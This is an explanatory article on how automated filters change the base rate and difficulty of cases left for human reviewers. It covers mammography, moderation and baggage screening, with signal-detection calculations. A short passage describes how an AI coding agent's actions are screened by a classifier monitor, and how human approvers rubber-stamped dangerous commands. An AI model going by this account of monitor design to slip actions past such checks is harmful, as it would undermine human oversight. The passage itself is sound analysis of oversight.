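# Prevalence effects and hard-case concentration in human review queues

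## What automated filtering leaves for human reviewers

Many organisations have more X-ray images, suitcases, circuit boards or social media posts to check than their staff can look at. They often let software decide the cases it can classify with high confidence and pass the rest to human reviewers. The reviewers then see a different mix of cases than they would without the software. Researchers, mostly in psychology and radiology, have studied how this mix affects reviewers' judgement.

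*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 examinations from BreastScreen Norway, in which screening had found 688 cancers, or about one in every 145 examinations. Software gave each examination a score of up to 10, with higher scores for more suspicious images. If the software had cleared every examination that scored 5 or below, with no radiologist looking at it, it would have removed 55,150 examinations, including 15 with cancer. The radiologists would have had 44,339 left to read, with 673 cancers among them, or about one in 66.

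Suppose a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) with a faint, ambiguous shadow and a score of 7 appears in both queues. Before the filter, a radiologist sees it after a long run of plainly normal images, and afterwards she sees it among images that mostly have something a little odd about them. Does she judge it differently because the surrounding cases have changed?

The figure of 15 lost cancers assumes that the radiologists would still find all of the other 673. If the new mix of cases led them to miss one in twenty, another 34 cancers would be missed, more than twice as many as the software misses. If the new mix made them quicker to suspect cancer, they might instead find some that the original readers overlooked, but perhaps also call back more healthy women.

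### Terms

A target is whatever the reviewer should catch, such as a cancer, a weapon, a defect, or a post that breaks the rules. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of cases in a stream that are or contain targets. The filter is the automated step that settles some cases, and the review queue is the cases that remain. A case is easy if the filter settles it with high confidence and hard otherwise. Both terms describe the software's performance, so a sarcastic post that a classifier can't settle with high confidence is a hard case even if it is clear to a person who speaks the language.

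Every yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes. The counts in the table below come from *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), in which Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand looked up what radiologists at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm had originally decided on 758 old screening mammograms. Half of the mammograms came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years.

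| | Reviewer flags the case | Reviewer passes the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Hit (232) | Miss (147) |
| **Not a target** | False alarm (6) | Correct rejection (373) |

The hit rate is the share of targets the reviewer catches, here 232 of 379, or 61%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets the reviewer wrongly flags, here 6 of 379, or just under 2%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so a change in prevalence alone does not arithmetically change either rate. If the hit rate changes after a filter is added, either the reviewer is behaving differently or the queue contains a different kind of target.

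A hit rate on its own tells us little about skill, since a reviewer who flags everything catches every target. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists have used since the 1960s, therefore splits performance into two quantities. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reviewer can tell targets from non-targets. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer requires before calling something a target. A conservative reviewer requires a lot and a liberal one requires little. In the simplest version of the theory:

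d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A positive c means the reviewer is conservative, or reluctant to raise an alarm, and a negative c means the reviewer is liberal. If we treat the hospital's decisions as those of a single reviewer, d′ is about 2.4 and c is about 0.9, so that reviewer discriminates well and is conservative.

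Al-Bazzaz and colleagues then had three radiologists read the same 758 mammograms again as one list in which half the women had cancer. The hit rate was 81% and the false-alarm rate was 33%. By the same formulas, c drops to about −0.2, a large shift in the liberal direction. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute this to the readers gradually realising how common cancer was in the list and unintentionally shifting their threshold.

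That may well be right, but d′ also fell, to about 1.3, and a change of threshold alone would not have affected it. The study's readers lacked the earlier images, biopsy histories and reported symptoms that the hospital's radiologists could consult, which could explain the drop. There is also no evidence that the same people made both sets of decisions, and two of the three study readers co-wrote the paper. The cases stayed the same while the mix around them changed, but other things changed too, so the study only comes close to answering the central question.

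The word "sensitivity" has two meanings in this literature. In medicine it means the hit rate (and "specificity" means one minus the false-alarm rate), while in psychology it means d′, a measure of how well observers tell targets from non-targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search and found no consistent effect of prevalence on d′. The same article cites experiments in which making targets rarer, and changing nothing else, raised the miss rate from 10% to 30 or 40%, which means that sensitivity in the medical sense fell from 90% to 60 or 70%. The observers had become more conservative about reporting targets, but their d′ stayed about the same. A radiologist who takes "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate could therefore be wrongly reassured by the pooled result.

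### Where the subject comes from

Radiologists were the first to raise the question of how prevalence affects reviewers. Caruso and colleagues recount that early theoretical and retrospective work, including a 1982 paper by H. L. Kundel, suggested that low prevalence could bias radiologists' decisions and make published accuracy figures hard to interpret. Later experiments with radiologists gave conflicting results on how much prevalence changed what readers could detect and how much it changed their decision thresholds. Cognitive psychologists came to the same problem through airport baggage screening, where weapons are extremely rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, a finding now called the low-prevalence effect.

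This research is the best available evidence on how prevalence alters judgement, but its conditions differ from those of filtered queues. Caruso and colleagues pooled comparisons between a condition in which roughly half the items were targets and one with far fewer, most often between 2 and 5%. The gap in prevalence was at least 25 percentage points, and larger gaps were associated with larger shifts in criterion. The Norwegian filter would raise prevalence by less than one percentage point, though this would more than double it. The pooled experiments do not establish whether the absolute or the relative increase matters to a working radiologist.

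The other source is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about operators who monitor automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they try to remove the operator from the system. But they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator is left with what she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designers may have given little thought to supporting the person doing them.

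Bainbridge also argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Operators learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results of their actions, and they recall best the knowledge they use often. Automating the routine work removes both the learning and the practice. Yet operators usually have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

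Human-factors researchers still start from this paper, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) opens by retelling it. But the paper is an argument supported by scattered studies of process control, and Bainbridge did not test what happens when a filter goes in front of a queue. Her operator also watches a process that hardly ever fails, whereas a queue reviewer has to make a decision every few seconds or minutes. Much of her concern is that people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a screen on which nothing happens. That concern applies to reviewers much less than her points about leftover tasks and fading skills.

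### Filters in use

Several industries now have such queues. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Sweden's MASAI screening trial, in which software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI has cut readers' workload in Denmark's national programme by about a third. In content moderation, Meta reserves "the most nuanced, complex, and high-stakes decisions" for people, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Social Media Today (2026) reported that TikTok made 94.1% of its roughly 104 million removals in the first half of 2026 without human review. At airports, scanners check hold luggage for explosives, and security officers examine the images of bags that set off an alarm. In electronics factories, cameras inspect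 circuit boards, and operators recheck the boards that the machine rejects.

A newer case is the approval of actions by AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands on a computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the replacement, in which a second model reviews each action and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. The user now hears about an action mostly when the agent asks for permission after a block, or when there have been three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can also write rules that force a prompt for particular actions.

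Anthropic made the change because users had more or less stopped reading the prompts and were approving 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a product to promote here. The testers were also working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people guarding their own files may refuse more often. More importantly, the experiment tested people on the old, unfiltered stream, in which nearly everything was harmless. It did not measure how well people judge the few prompts that still reach them after filtering, which are a very different mix.

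### What a filter changes

Installing a filter changes several features of the reviewers' work at once. The most obvious is prevalence, which can rise or fall. Software that clears normal mammograms makes cancers more common among those that remain. Software that deletes flagrant violations makes violations rarer in the moderators' queue if it removes a larger share of them than of the harmless posts.

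Filtering also changes how difficult the cases are. The healthy mammograms left in the Norwegian queue are those the software scored as most suspicious, so they probably resemble cancers more than the ones it removed. A radiologist whose skill and threshold are unchanged may raise false alarms more often, because a larger share of the images contain suspicious shadows.

Filtering also removes clear examples. Plainly normal scans and blatant violations are easy to judge, but seeing them helps reviewers remember what normal and blatant look like, and helps beginners learn it. Bainbridge's point that people keep some knowledge only by using it applies here.

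The effect of filtering on pace is easier to overlook. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, as *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* points out, and radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal examinations. If filtering removes the simplest of these, the average remaining case probably takes longer. The Norwegian estimate of a 55% smaller reading volume refers to the number of examinations, so the saving in hours could be much smaller. A manager who keeps the old hourly quota is in effect asking reviewers to work faster. The quick cases may also have given radiologists short rests.

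The last change is in the content reviewers see. When filtering removes the harmless posts, a moderator's working day can contain a much higher concentration of cruelty and abuse. Radiologists are hardly affected emotionally by whether the images in a day's list are similar or varied.

Researchers study these changes separately because they can produce the same symptom but need different remedies. If false alarms rise after a filter is introduced, reviewers may have become more willing to report a target because targets are now more common, and information about the true base rate might help. Or the remaining non-targets may look more like targets. In that case reviewers need better images, more time or a second opinion, and advice about their threshold could cause them to miss more targets. The changes can also offset each other: higher prevalence may raise the hit rate while harder targets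 lower it, and a supervisor who sees a steady rate will conclude that nothing has happened. A before-and-after comparison in a working clinic or moderation centre measures only the combined effect. Laboratory experiments can vary one thing at a time, but usually with simpler images and lower stakes.

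## How a filter changes the base rate and difficulty of the queue

The same software, given the same incoming cases, can raise or lower the prevalence of targets in the review queue, depending on which decisions the organisation lets it make without human review.

### Calculating prevalence in the queue

Suppose 10,000 cases arrive and 100 of them are targets, so prevalence is 1%. The software clears 70% of the 9,900 non-targets, which leaves 2,970, and wrongly clears two targets. The reviewers receive 3,068 cases, including 98 targets, so prevalence more than triples to 3.2%.

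Now suppose the organisation also lets the software act on the targets it classifies with high confidence, as a social media platform does when it deletes posts automatically. The software handles 80 blatant targets, and the reviewers receive 2,988 cases, 18 of which are targets. Prevalence is now 0.6%, lower than it was without any filter.

| | Targets | Non-targets | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
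| All incoming cases | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
| Queue if the software only clears non-targets | 98 | 2,970 | 3.2% |
| Queue if it also settles blatant targets | 18 | 2,970 | 0.6% |

The non-targets are the same 2,970 cases in both queues. But a reviewer should use a different criterion for each queue, because the best criterion depends on how common targets are.

For the general case, let p be the prevalence in the incoming stream, t the share of targets that the filter passes on to reviewers, and n the share of non-targets that it passes on. The prevalence in the queue is then:

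p(queue) = p × t / [p × t + (1 − p) × n]

The numerator is the share of all incoming cases that are targets and reach a reviewer, and the denominator is the share that reach a reviewer at all. Odds, the number of targets for each non-target, are often easier to work with because the filter multiplies them by t/n. In the example, n is 0.30 in both queues, while t is 0.98 in the first and 0.18 in the second, so the odds are multiplied by 3.3 in the first queue and by 0.6 in the second. Prevalence stays the same if t equals n, which would happen here if the software settled 68 blatant targets instead of 80, leaving 30 targets in a queue of 3,000.

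Nobody can work out t from the queue alone, because it doesn't include the targets that the filter wrongly cleared. Someone has to check a sample of the cleared cases or wait until the missed cancers are discovered.

In breast screening, a filter can raise or lower the prevalence of cancer in the queue, depending on which scores it removes. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, an open-source model called Mirai scored 114,229 old mammograms, of which 864 (0.76%) came from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. If the software had cleared every mammogram with a score of 0.20 or below, radiologists would have had 29,009 left to read, including 641 cancers (2.2%). If a clinic instead cleared scores up to 0.05 and sent every woman with a score above 0.50 straight for further tests, radiologists would read only the middle band, which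 held 426 cancers in 66,379 mammograms (0.64%, slightly below the original 0.76%). The study does not propose this second arrangement, and few clinics would want it, since only 389 of the 6,723 mammograms scoring above 0.50 came from women with cancer.

A filter can also leave prevalence roughly unchanged. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the use of software that decides the examinations it confidently classifies as normal or cancer and refers the rest to a radiologist. At two German screening sites whose data had not been used to build the software, it correctly cleared 63% of examinations as normal. The article describes cancer as about as common in the referred examinations as in the whole population. If so, the formula implies that the software also decided a similar share of the cancers,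 about two-thirds. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites where a later version of that software was in use. The software tagged 57% of the examinations as normal, including 45 of the 2,881 in which screening found cancer. The figure of 45 is a minimum, because it leaves out any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Radiologists could still read the tagged examinations, but if the clinics had removed them, prevalence among the rest would have been 1.4%, compared with 0.6% overall. Closely related products from one company could therefore leave prevalence almost unchanged or more than double it, depending on whether the clinic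 also let the software settle the most suspicious examinations.

### Cases that are hard for software and cases that are hard for people

Reviewers see the cases that were ambiguous to the software. Some are hard for anybody, such as a faint shadow in dense breast tissue, and others are hard only for the software, such as a sarcastic post that any speaker of the language understands.

How hard the queue feels depends on how much the cases that are difficult for the software overlap with those that are difficult for reviewers. If most of the queue consists of cases like that post, the work may feel no harder than before. But if the same cases are difficult for both, the filter has removed the ones reviewers found easy.

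One way to measure the overlap is to ask whether people and software make mistakes on the same items. Raw agreement is misleading here, since two observers who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items even if their errors are unrelated. Researchers therefore use a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

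Two observers agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. A κ of 0 means their errors coincide no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. If the two observers above agreed on 91% of items, κ would be 0.5.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 vision models with ten people who had identified objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched people's errors as closely as people matched each other's. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of that level. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed older results for 52 neural networks on distorted photographs and also found that people's errors were more like each other's than like the networks'. These results suggest that models' errors overlap substantially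 but incompletely with people's, at least for recognising simple objects.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used tasks closer to review work. They assembled 3,957 questions of the kind that come up when people check AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. For each question they took the most common answer from three paid raters. These answers were right 62.5% of the time, and those of the language model Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The questions the model got wrong were much harder for people too. The raters' answers were right on only 37% of them, whereas their accuracy on the questions the model got right works out at about 76%. The exact figures probably don't carry over to other queues, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models often fail.

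A filter also has to predict which answers are wrong, usually from the model's confidence. In the same study, given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for using confidence to choose between the human's answer and the model's. Even when they picked the best rule for each setup after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. A question that the model answers wrongly with high confidence might never reach a reviewer, even if a person would find it easy.

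The Mirai mammograms show difficulty in a filtered queue more directly, because the records include what radiologists decided about each one in ordinary practice. Radiologists had missed 82 (37%) of the 223 cancers that the software would clear at the 0.20 threshold, but only 66 (10%) of the 641 that it would keep. Among women without cancer, they had recalled 7% of those the software would clear and 12% of those it would keep. A filter that clears low scores therefore leaves radiologists with easier cancers and harder healthy cases. Some of the cancers that everyone missed may not have been visible on the images.

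If the radiologists had made the same decision about every mammogram that stayed in the queue as they did without the filter, their hit rate would still have risen from 83% to 90% and their false-alarm rate from 8% to 12%, because the filter changed which cases counted. Under signal detection theory, their criterion would seem to drop from about 0.2 to about 0, although their behaviour had not changed.

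Reading times also suggest that the unclassified examinations were harder. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. But the radiologists could see the tag, so they may have read the tagged examinations faster partly because they trusted the software.

An organisation can reduce the overlap by choosing cases for review according to how likely both the reviewer and the algorithm are to get them wrong. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied photographs of the retina that doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease, and estimated how likely a doctor and the algorithm each were to misjudge each photograph. The algorithm made fewer errors overall (about 4%, against 5.5% for doctors), and doctors were more reliable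 on only about 5% of the photographs. Yet dividing the work between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Sending doctors the photographs on which the algorithm was uncertain reduced errors, but sending them those on which their predicted error was lowest relative to the algorithm's reduced errors further.

That makes sense because selecting by uncertainty alone picks out photographs that are hard for everyone as well as those that are hard only for the algorithm. Some of the gain came from having more doctors look at each remaining photograph. The method needs records of human error on individual cases, which many organisations don't have. It can also mean leaving the algorithm to decide some cases that are hard for everyone, which a hospital may not accept even if the average error rate falls.

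### Which targets the software passes on

Software tends to be less confident about kinds of cases that were rare in its training data. Targets are often rare there, so they may be especially likely to end up in the queue. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Much of the Same* with three methods of deferral (handing a case to a person). Selective prediction defers the cases in which the classifier's highest probability is low. Compare confidence, from Raghu and colleagues, also estimates how likely a person is to err. Realizable surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral rule together.

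On chest X-rays, the target was a collapsed lung, which appeared in 3.21% of the training images. Pesenti and colleagues set each method to defer about 10% of all cases. The methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the images with a collapsed lung, roughly four to five times the overall rate, and left the rest to the software. If the condition was as rare in the test images as in the training images, it would have made up about 12% to 16% of the resulting queue.

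The other three datasets contained galaxies, tweets and everyday objects. For each, the researchers made one class scarcer in the training data, retrained the software and looked at which cases it deferred. For the tweets, that class rose from about half of the deferred cases to about 90% with all three methods. For the objects, it rose from 6% or 7% to around 30%. For the galaxies, it rose to about 90% with two methods but only to 67% with the third, compare confidence.

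These experiments show that the mix in a queue depends on the software's training as well as on the incoming cases. If a platform retrains its classifier with many more examples of one kind of violation, the classifier may handle most of those posts itself, and moderators will see fewer of them even though users are posting as many as before. Such shifts could affect moderators' accuracy, since people in a user study by the same team did worse on lopsided queues of galaxy images than on balanced ones.

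Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, found a similar imbalance when they ran a filter on old ultrasound images from 811 patients, 265 of whom (33%) had cancer. They set the software to keep the roughly 90% of patients it was most confident about. It deferred the other 76, of whom 44 (58%) had cancer. In terms of the formula, it deferred 17% of the malignant cases and 6% of the benign ones, which multiplied the odds of cancer by 2.8.

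However, the software classified the other 221 patients with cancer itself, and it labeled 46 of them benign. So it wrongly cleared slightly more cancers than it sent for review. A doctor who worked through the queue would see cancer in more than half of the patients and might assume that the software was catching nearly all of it. The percentages would be very different in screening, because every patient in this dataset had already had a biopsy. No doctor reviewed the deferred cases, so the study doesn't show how well people would handle them.

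### Rare subtypes in a queue full of targets

A queue with many targets can still contain almost none of a particular subtype. A filter that sends 30% of all cases to the queue can make a subtype at most about 3.3 times as common there, even if it sends every example. A subtype that appears once in 10,000 incoming cases will appear at most about once in 3,000 cases in the queue.

The German screening data include such a subtype. Of the 2,881 cancers, 54 were at stage 3 and two at stage 4, the most advanced stages. Even if the software had tagged none of these 56 as normal, they would have made up only about one in 3,600 of the remaining examinations, compared with one in 70 for cancer of any kind. Advanced cancers may be conspicuous enough that their rarity matters little. But the same arithmetic applies to small or unusual cancers, and reviewers can miss very rare types of target even when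 other targets are common.

The software's confidence determines whether filtering makes a rare subtype more or less common in the queue. If the software has low confidence on the subtype, as the experiments by Pesenti and colleagues suggest, it will pass on a large share and reviewers will see the subtype more often than before. But the software may classify an unusual target as harmless. If it clears most examples with high confidence, as it did with the 46 ultrasound patients, the subtype becomes rarer in the queue than in the incoming stream. To find out which is happening, an organisation has to count each subtype separately, both in the queue and in a sample of cleared cases.

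## How reviewers' decision thresholds move with the base rate

Signal detection theory can be used to measure reviewers' performance and to calculate the best criterion for a given prevalence, so researchers can judge whether people adjust correctly. In experiments, people move their criterion toward the best one, but usually not far enough. After a filter is applied, however, the best criterion sometimes stays the same.

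### Calculating the best threshold

The theory assumes that every case gives the reviewer an amount of evidence, x, which is higher the more the case looks like a target. The values of x for non-targets form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those for targets form a bell curve of the same width with a mean of d′. The equal widths are a simplifying assumption, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains with Gustav Fechner's work on how people judge which of two weights is heavier. Because the curves overlap, some healthy mammograms look more suspicious than some cancers, and no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

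The likelihood ratio compares how often a given value of x occurs among targets and among non-targets. For these two curves it is:

LR(x) = exp(d′ × x − d′²/2)

The likelihood ratio is 1 at the midpoint between the two means, where the curves cross. The criterion c is the distance from that midpoint to the reviewer's threshold, so the ratio at the threshold is exp(d′ × c).

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is a target equal the odds before anyone looked at it, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Flagging the case is the better choice if those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. After rearranging, the reviewer should flag a case when its likelihood ratio is above

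β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and since the likelihood ratio at the threshold is exp(d′ × c), the best criterion is

c = ln β / d′

For example, a reviewer might have a d′ of 2 and work in an organisation where a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 1% there are 99 non-targets for each target, so the best β is 99/50, or 1.98, which puts the threshold c at 0.34. The hit rate is the share of the target curve above this threshold, about 75%, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the non-target curve above it, about 9%. The table repeats the calculation for the two example queues in the previous section.

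| Prevalence | β | c | Best hit rate | Best false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (no filter) | 1.98 | 0.34 | 75% | 9% |
| 3.2% (software clears non-targets) | 0.61 | −0.25 | 89% | 23% |
| 0.6% (software also settles blatant targets) | 3.30 | 0.60 | 66% | 6% |

When targets make up 0.6% of the queue, the best possible reviewer still misses a third of them, even though each miss is serious. Targets are so rare that lowering the threshold further would add more than 50 false alarms for each extra target caught.

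Adjusting the threshold helps more in the 3.2% queue than in the 0.6% queue. In the 3.2% queue, a reviewer who kept the old threshold would miss 25 of the 98 targets and raise 267 false alarms, while one who used the new threshold would miss 10 and raise 673. If we count each miss as 50 false alarms, adjusting lowers the weighted total of errors by about a fifth in that queue, but by only about 5% in the 0.6% queue.

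Few organisations have an agreed figure for the cost of a miss. A different figure would shift every value of c in the table by the same amount, so the differences between rows would not change. For a given change in base rate, the reviewer should therefore move her criterion equally far whether a miss costs 5 or 500 times as much as a false alarm.

### When the threshold should stay where it is

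These calculations treat the change in prevalence as new information about each case. Whether it really is depends on what evidence the filter used.

Suppose a case has passed the filter and gives the reviewer evidence x. The odds that it is a target are then:

odds = [p / (1 − p)] × LR(x) × [share of targets with evidence x that the filter passes / share of non-targets with evidence x that it passes]

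Here p and LR(x) are the prevalence and likelihood ratio before filtering. The last term covers only cases that look the same to the reviewer. It is above 1 if the filter can still distinguish some targets from non-targets among those cases.

If the filter used only evidence that the reviewer also has, it treats all cases with the same x alike. The last term is then 1, and the odds are the same as without a filter. Prevalence in the queue may have tripled, but the remaining non-targets also look more like targets, and the two changes cancel exactly. The reviewer learns nothing new from the fact that a case passed the filter, so her threshold on x should not change.

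At the other extreme, the filter's decision and the reviewer's evidence may be independent within each class. Targets the filter passes then look no different to the reviewer from targets it removes, and the same holds for non-targets. In this case the last term equals t/n, the factor by which the filter multiplies the odds in the queue, and the threshold should move all the way to its new value. The figures in the table assume this independence.

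Suppose that 2% of images that look to the radiologist like the earlier mammogram, with its faint, ambiguous shadow, show cancer. The Norwegian filter would multiply the odds of cancer in her queue by about 2.2. If the software's score were independent of what she sees, the risk for this image would rise to about 4%, and she should be more willing to recall the woman. If the score depended only on the same shadow, the risk would still be 2%, and she should make the same decision as before, even though cancer is more than twice as common in her queue.

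The condition also applies when a filter makes targets rarer. If software deletes the posts that a moderator would have recognised as blatant violations herself, their absence is no evidence about the borderline post she is reviewing. She would be wrong to become more reluctant to remove it because she had seen few violations that day.

Most filters probably fall between the two extremes, since software and people make some of the same errors. In the worked example, the software must use some evidence that the reviewer lacks, because it cleared 70% of the non-targets but only two of the 100 targets. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who cleared the same share of non-targets would clear about seven targets. So she should move her threshold, but perhaps not all the way to the value in the table. To estimate how far, an organisation could take old cases that reviewers had rated equally suspicious and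 check how much more often the filter sends targets to review than non-targets.

Laboratory experimenters usually change prevalence by showing more or fewer targets, without changing what targets and non-targets look like. This resembles a filter whose evidence is independent of the reviewer's. A threshold shift that is right in the laboratory could therefore be too large in a queue where the software and the reviewer rely on much the same evidence.

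### How people respond to rare and common targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people without screening experience to look for objects against a noisy background, a rough imitation of baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (cited in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

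Under the formula, the best threshold rises as targets become rarer, however harmful a miss is. If misses are very harmful, the reviewer should start from a more liberal threshold, but she should still become more conservative as targets become rarer. People often describe this result as a failure, and a security officer who missed 30% of weapons would be dangerous. But a higher miss rate doesn't by itself show that people adjusted wrongly. That depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how far they moved their thresholds.

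Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that prevalence affects both the criterion for judging each item and the point at which a searcher who has found nothing stops looking. They tested another possible explanation, that observers get into the habit of quickly answering "absent" when nearly every image is empty, by using simulated bags, 98% of which contained a target. People did not answer "present" faster, as they should have if frequent answers simply became hasty. They did raise more false alarms, and they took much longer to give the rare answer, "absent".

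The shift at high prevalence matters when a filter sends reviewers mostly targets. In the breast ultrasound simulation described earlier, 58% of the deferred patients had cancer. Reviewers of such a queue might start flagging too many harmless cases.

In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence smoothly over 1,000 trials, from 100% down to zero and back up. The criterion followed prevalence while d′ stayed about the same, but it followed with a lag, so observers behaved differently at the same prevalence depending on whether it was falling or rising. Wolfe and Van Wert estimated from the size of the lag that people judge prevalence from roughly the last four dozen trials.

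Other estimates are shorter. Brown and Steyvers alternated blocks of easy and difficult decisions and found that people took about 14 trials on average to adjust their criterion. This is relevant to filtering, which changes difficulty as well as prevalence. Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019), in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, asked 11 people to sort tilted ellipses into two categories. Every 80 to 120 trials, one category's share of the trials jumped to a different value between 20% and 80%. In their favoured model, each trial's influence faded after about five more trials, so people's criterion kept drifting even while the true share stayed constant.

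Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011), in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, tested whether recent prevalence affects how long people search. In a simulated baggage search, the number of the last ten bags that contained a weapon had no reliable effect on search time for the next bag. In a larger dataset from a search for a letter T among Ls, the last ten trials had a small but statistically reliable effect. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that each trial slightly changes a person's estimate of prevalence and that its influence then fades, so people may not rely on a fixed number of recent trials.

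These memory spans are too short to track the base rates in most review queues. A run of 50 cases contains no targets about 61% of the time at a prevalence of 1%, and about 20% of the time at 3.2%. A reviewer who relied on her last 50 cases would often be unable to tell whether a filter had tripled prevalence or left it unchanged. She would need several hundred cases, and she would need to know which were targets.

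### What the combined experiments show

In their meta-analysis of 62 comparisons, Caruso and colleagues expressed each criterion shift as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two conditions divided by how much individual observers vary. The average shift was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), and the negative sign means that observers were more conservative at low prevalence. This effect is unusually large for psychology. The average for d′ was only 0.13, and its interval (−0.11 to 0.37) included zero.

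The size of the criterion shift varied a lot between studies. Caruso and colleagues calculate that the g in a new study could fall anywhere from −3.50 (a huge shift) to −0.10 (almost none). They found no significant difference in the shift between novices and professionals, or between medical images and simulated baggage.

Feedback explained some of the variation. The shift was 0.97 larger in studies that told observers after every trial whether they had been right than in studies without feedback. Caruso and colleagues think this is because the most frequent message at low prevalence is that the observer was right to answer "absent", which strengthens the expectation that targets are rare. They warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces, where reviewers seldom find out at once whether they were right. In some tasks the shift reverses without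 feedback. Summaries of performance after each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates of their effect came from a single publication.

There are also signs that the average is too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between experimental designs are the likelier explanation. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications did not report enough data. The exact size of the effect does not seem secure to me, but its direction does, though only because so many designs agree on it.

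The prevalence ranges the studies compared are a bigger problem for anyone who runs a filtered queue. Caruso and colleagues compared conditions with 1% to 30% targets against conditions with 40% to 60%, but many filters change prevalence only within the low range. Caruso and colleagues found that g grew by about 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If that also held for small differences, a rise from 1% to 3.2% would shift the criterion by only about 0.12.

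The best criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds instead. Going from 3% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 32, and going from 1% to 3.2% multiplies them by 3.3, which is about a third as far on a logarithmic scale. If people respond to odds, we might expect a third of the average shift, or about 0.6. The two predictions differ by a factor of five, and we can't tell from the meta-analysis which is right, because the gaps in prevalence it covers are much larger.

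Some evidence suggests that small differences in frequency matter when targets are very rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. These percentages refer to each kind of item, though, not to targets as a whole. Players may also have been less familiar with what the rarest items looked like, which would lower their hit rate without changing their criterion.

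### Adjusting by less than the best amount

In the baggage experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, fifteen novices searched for guns and knives in blocks of 300 bags, with weapons in 6%, 50% or 94% of them. Their d′ was 3.6 at both 6% and 94% prevalence, but their criterion fell from 0.6 to −0.3, a shift of 0.9. The best shift under the formula was about 1.5, regardless of how the two errors are weighted, so the novices moved their criterion about 60% as far as they should have.

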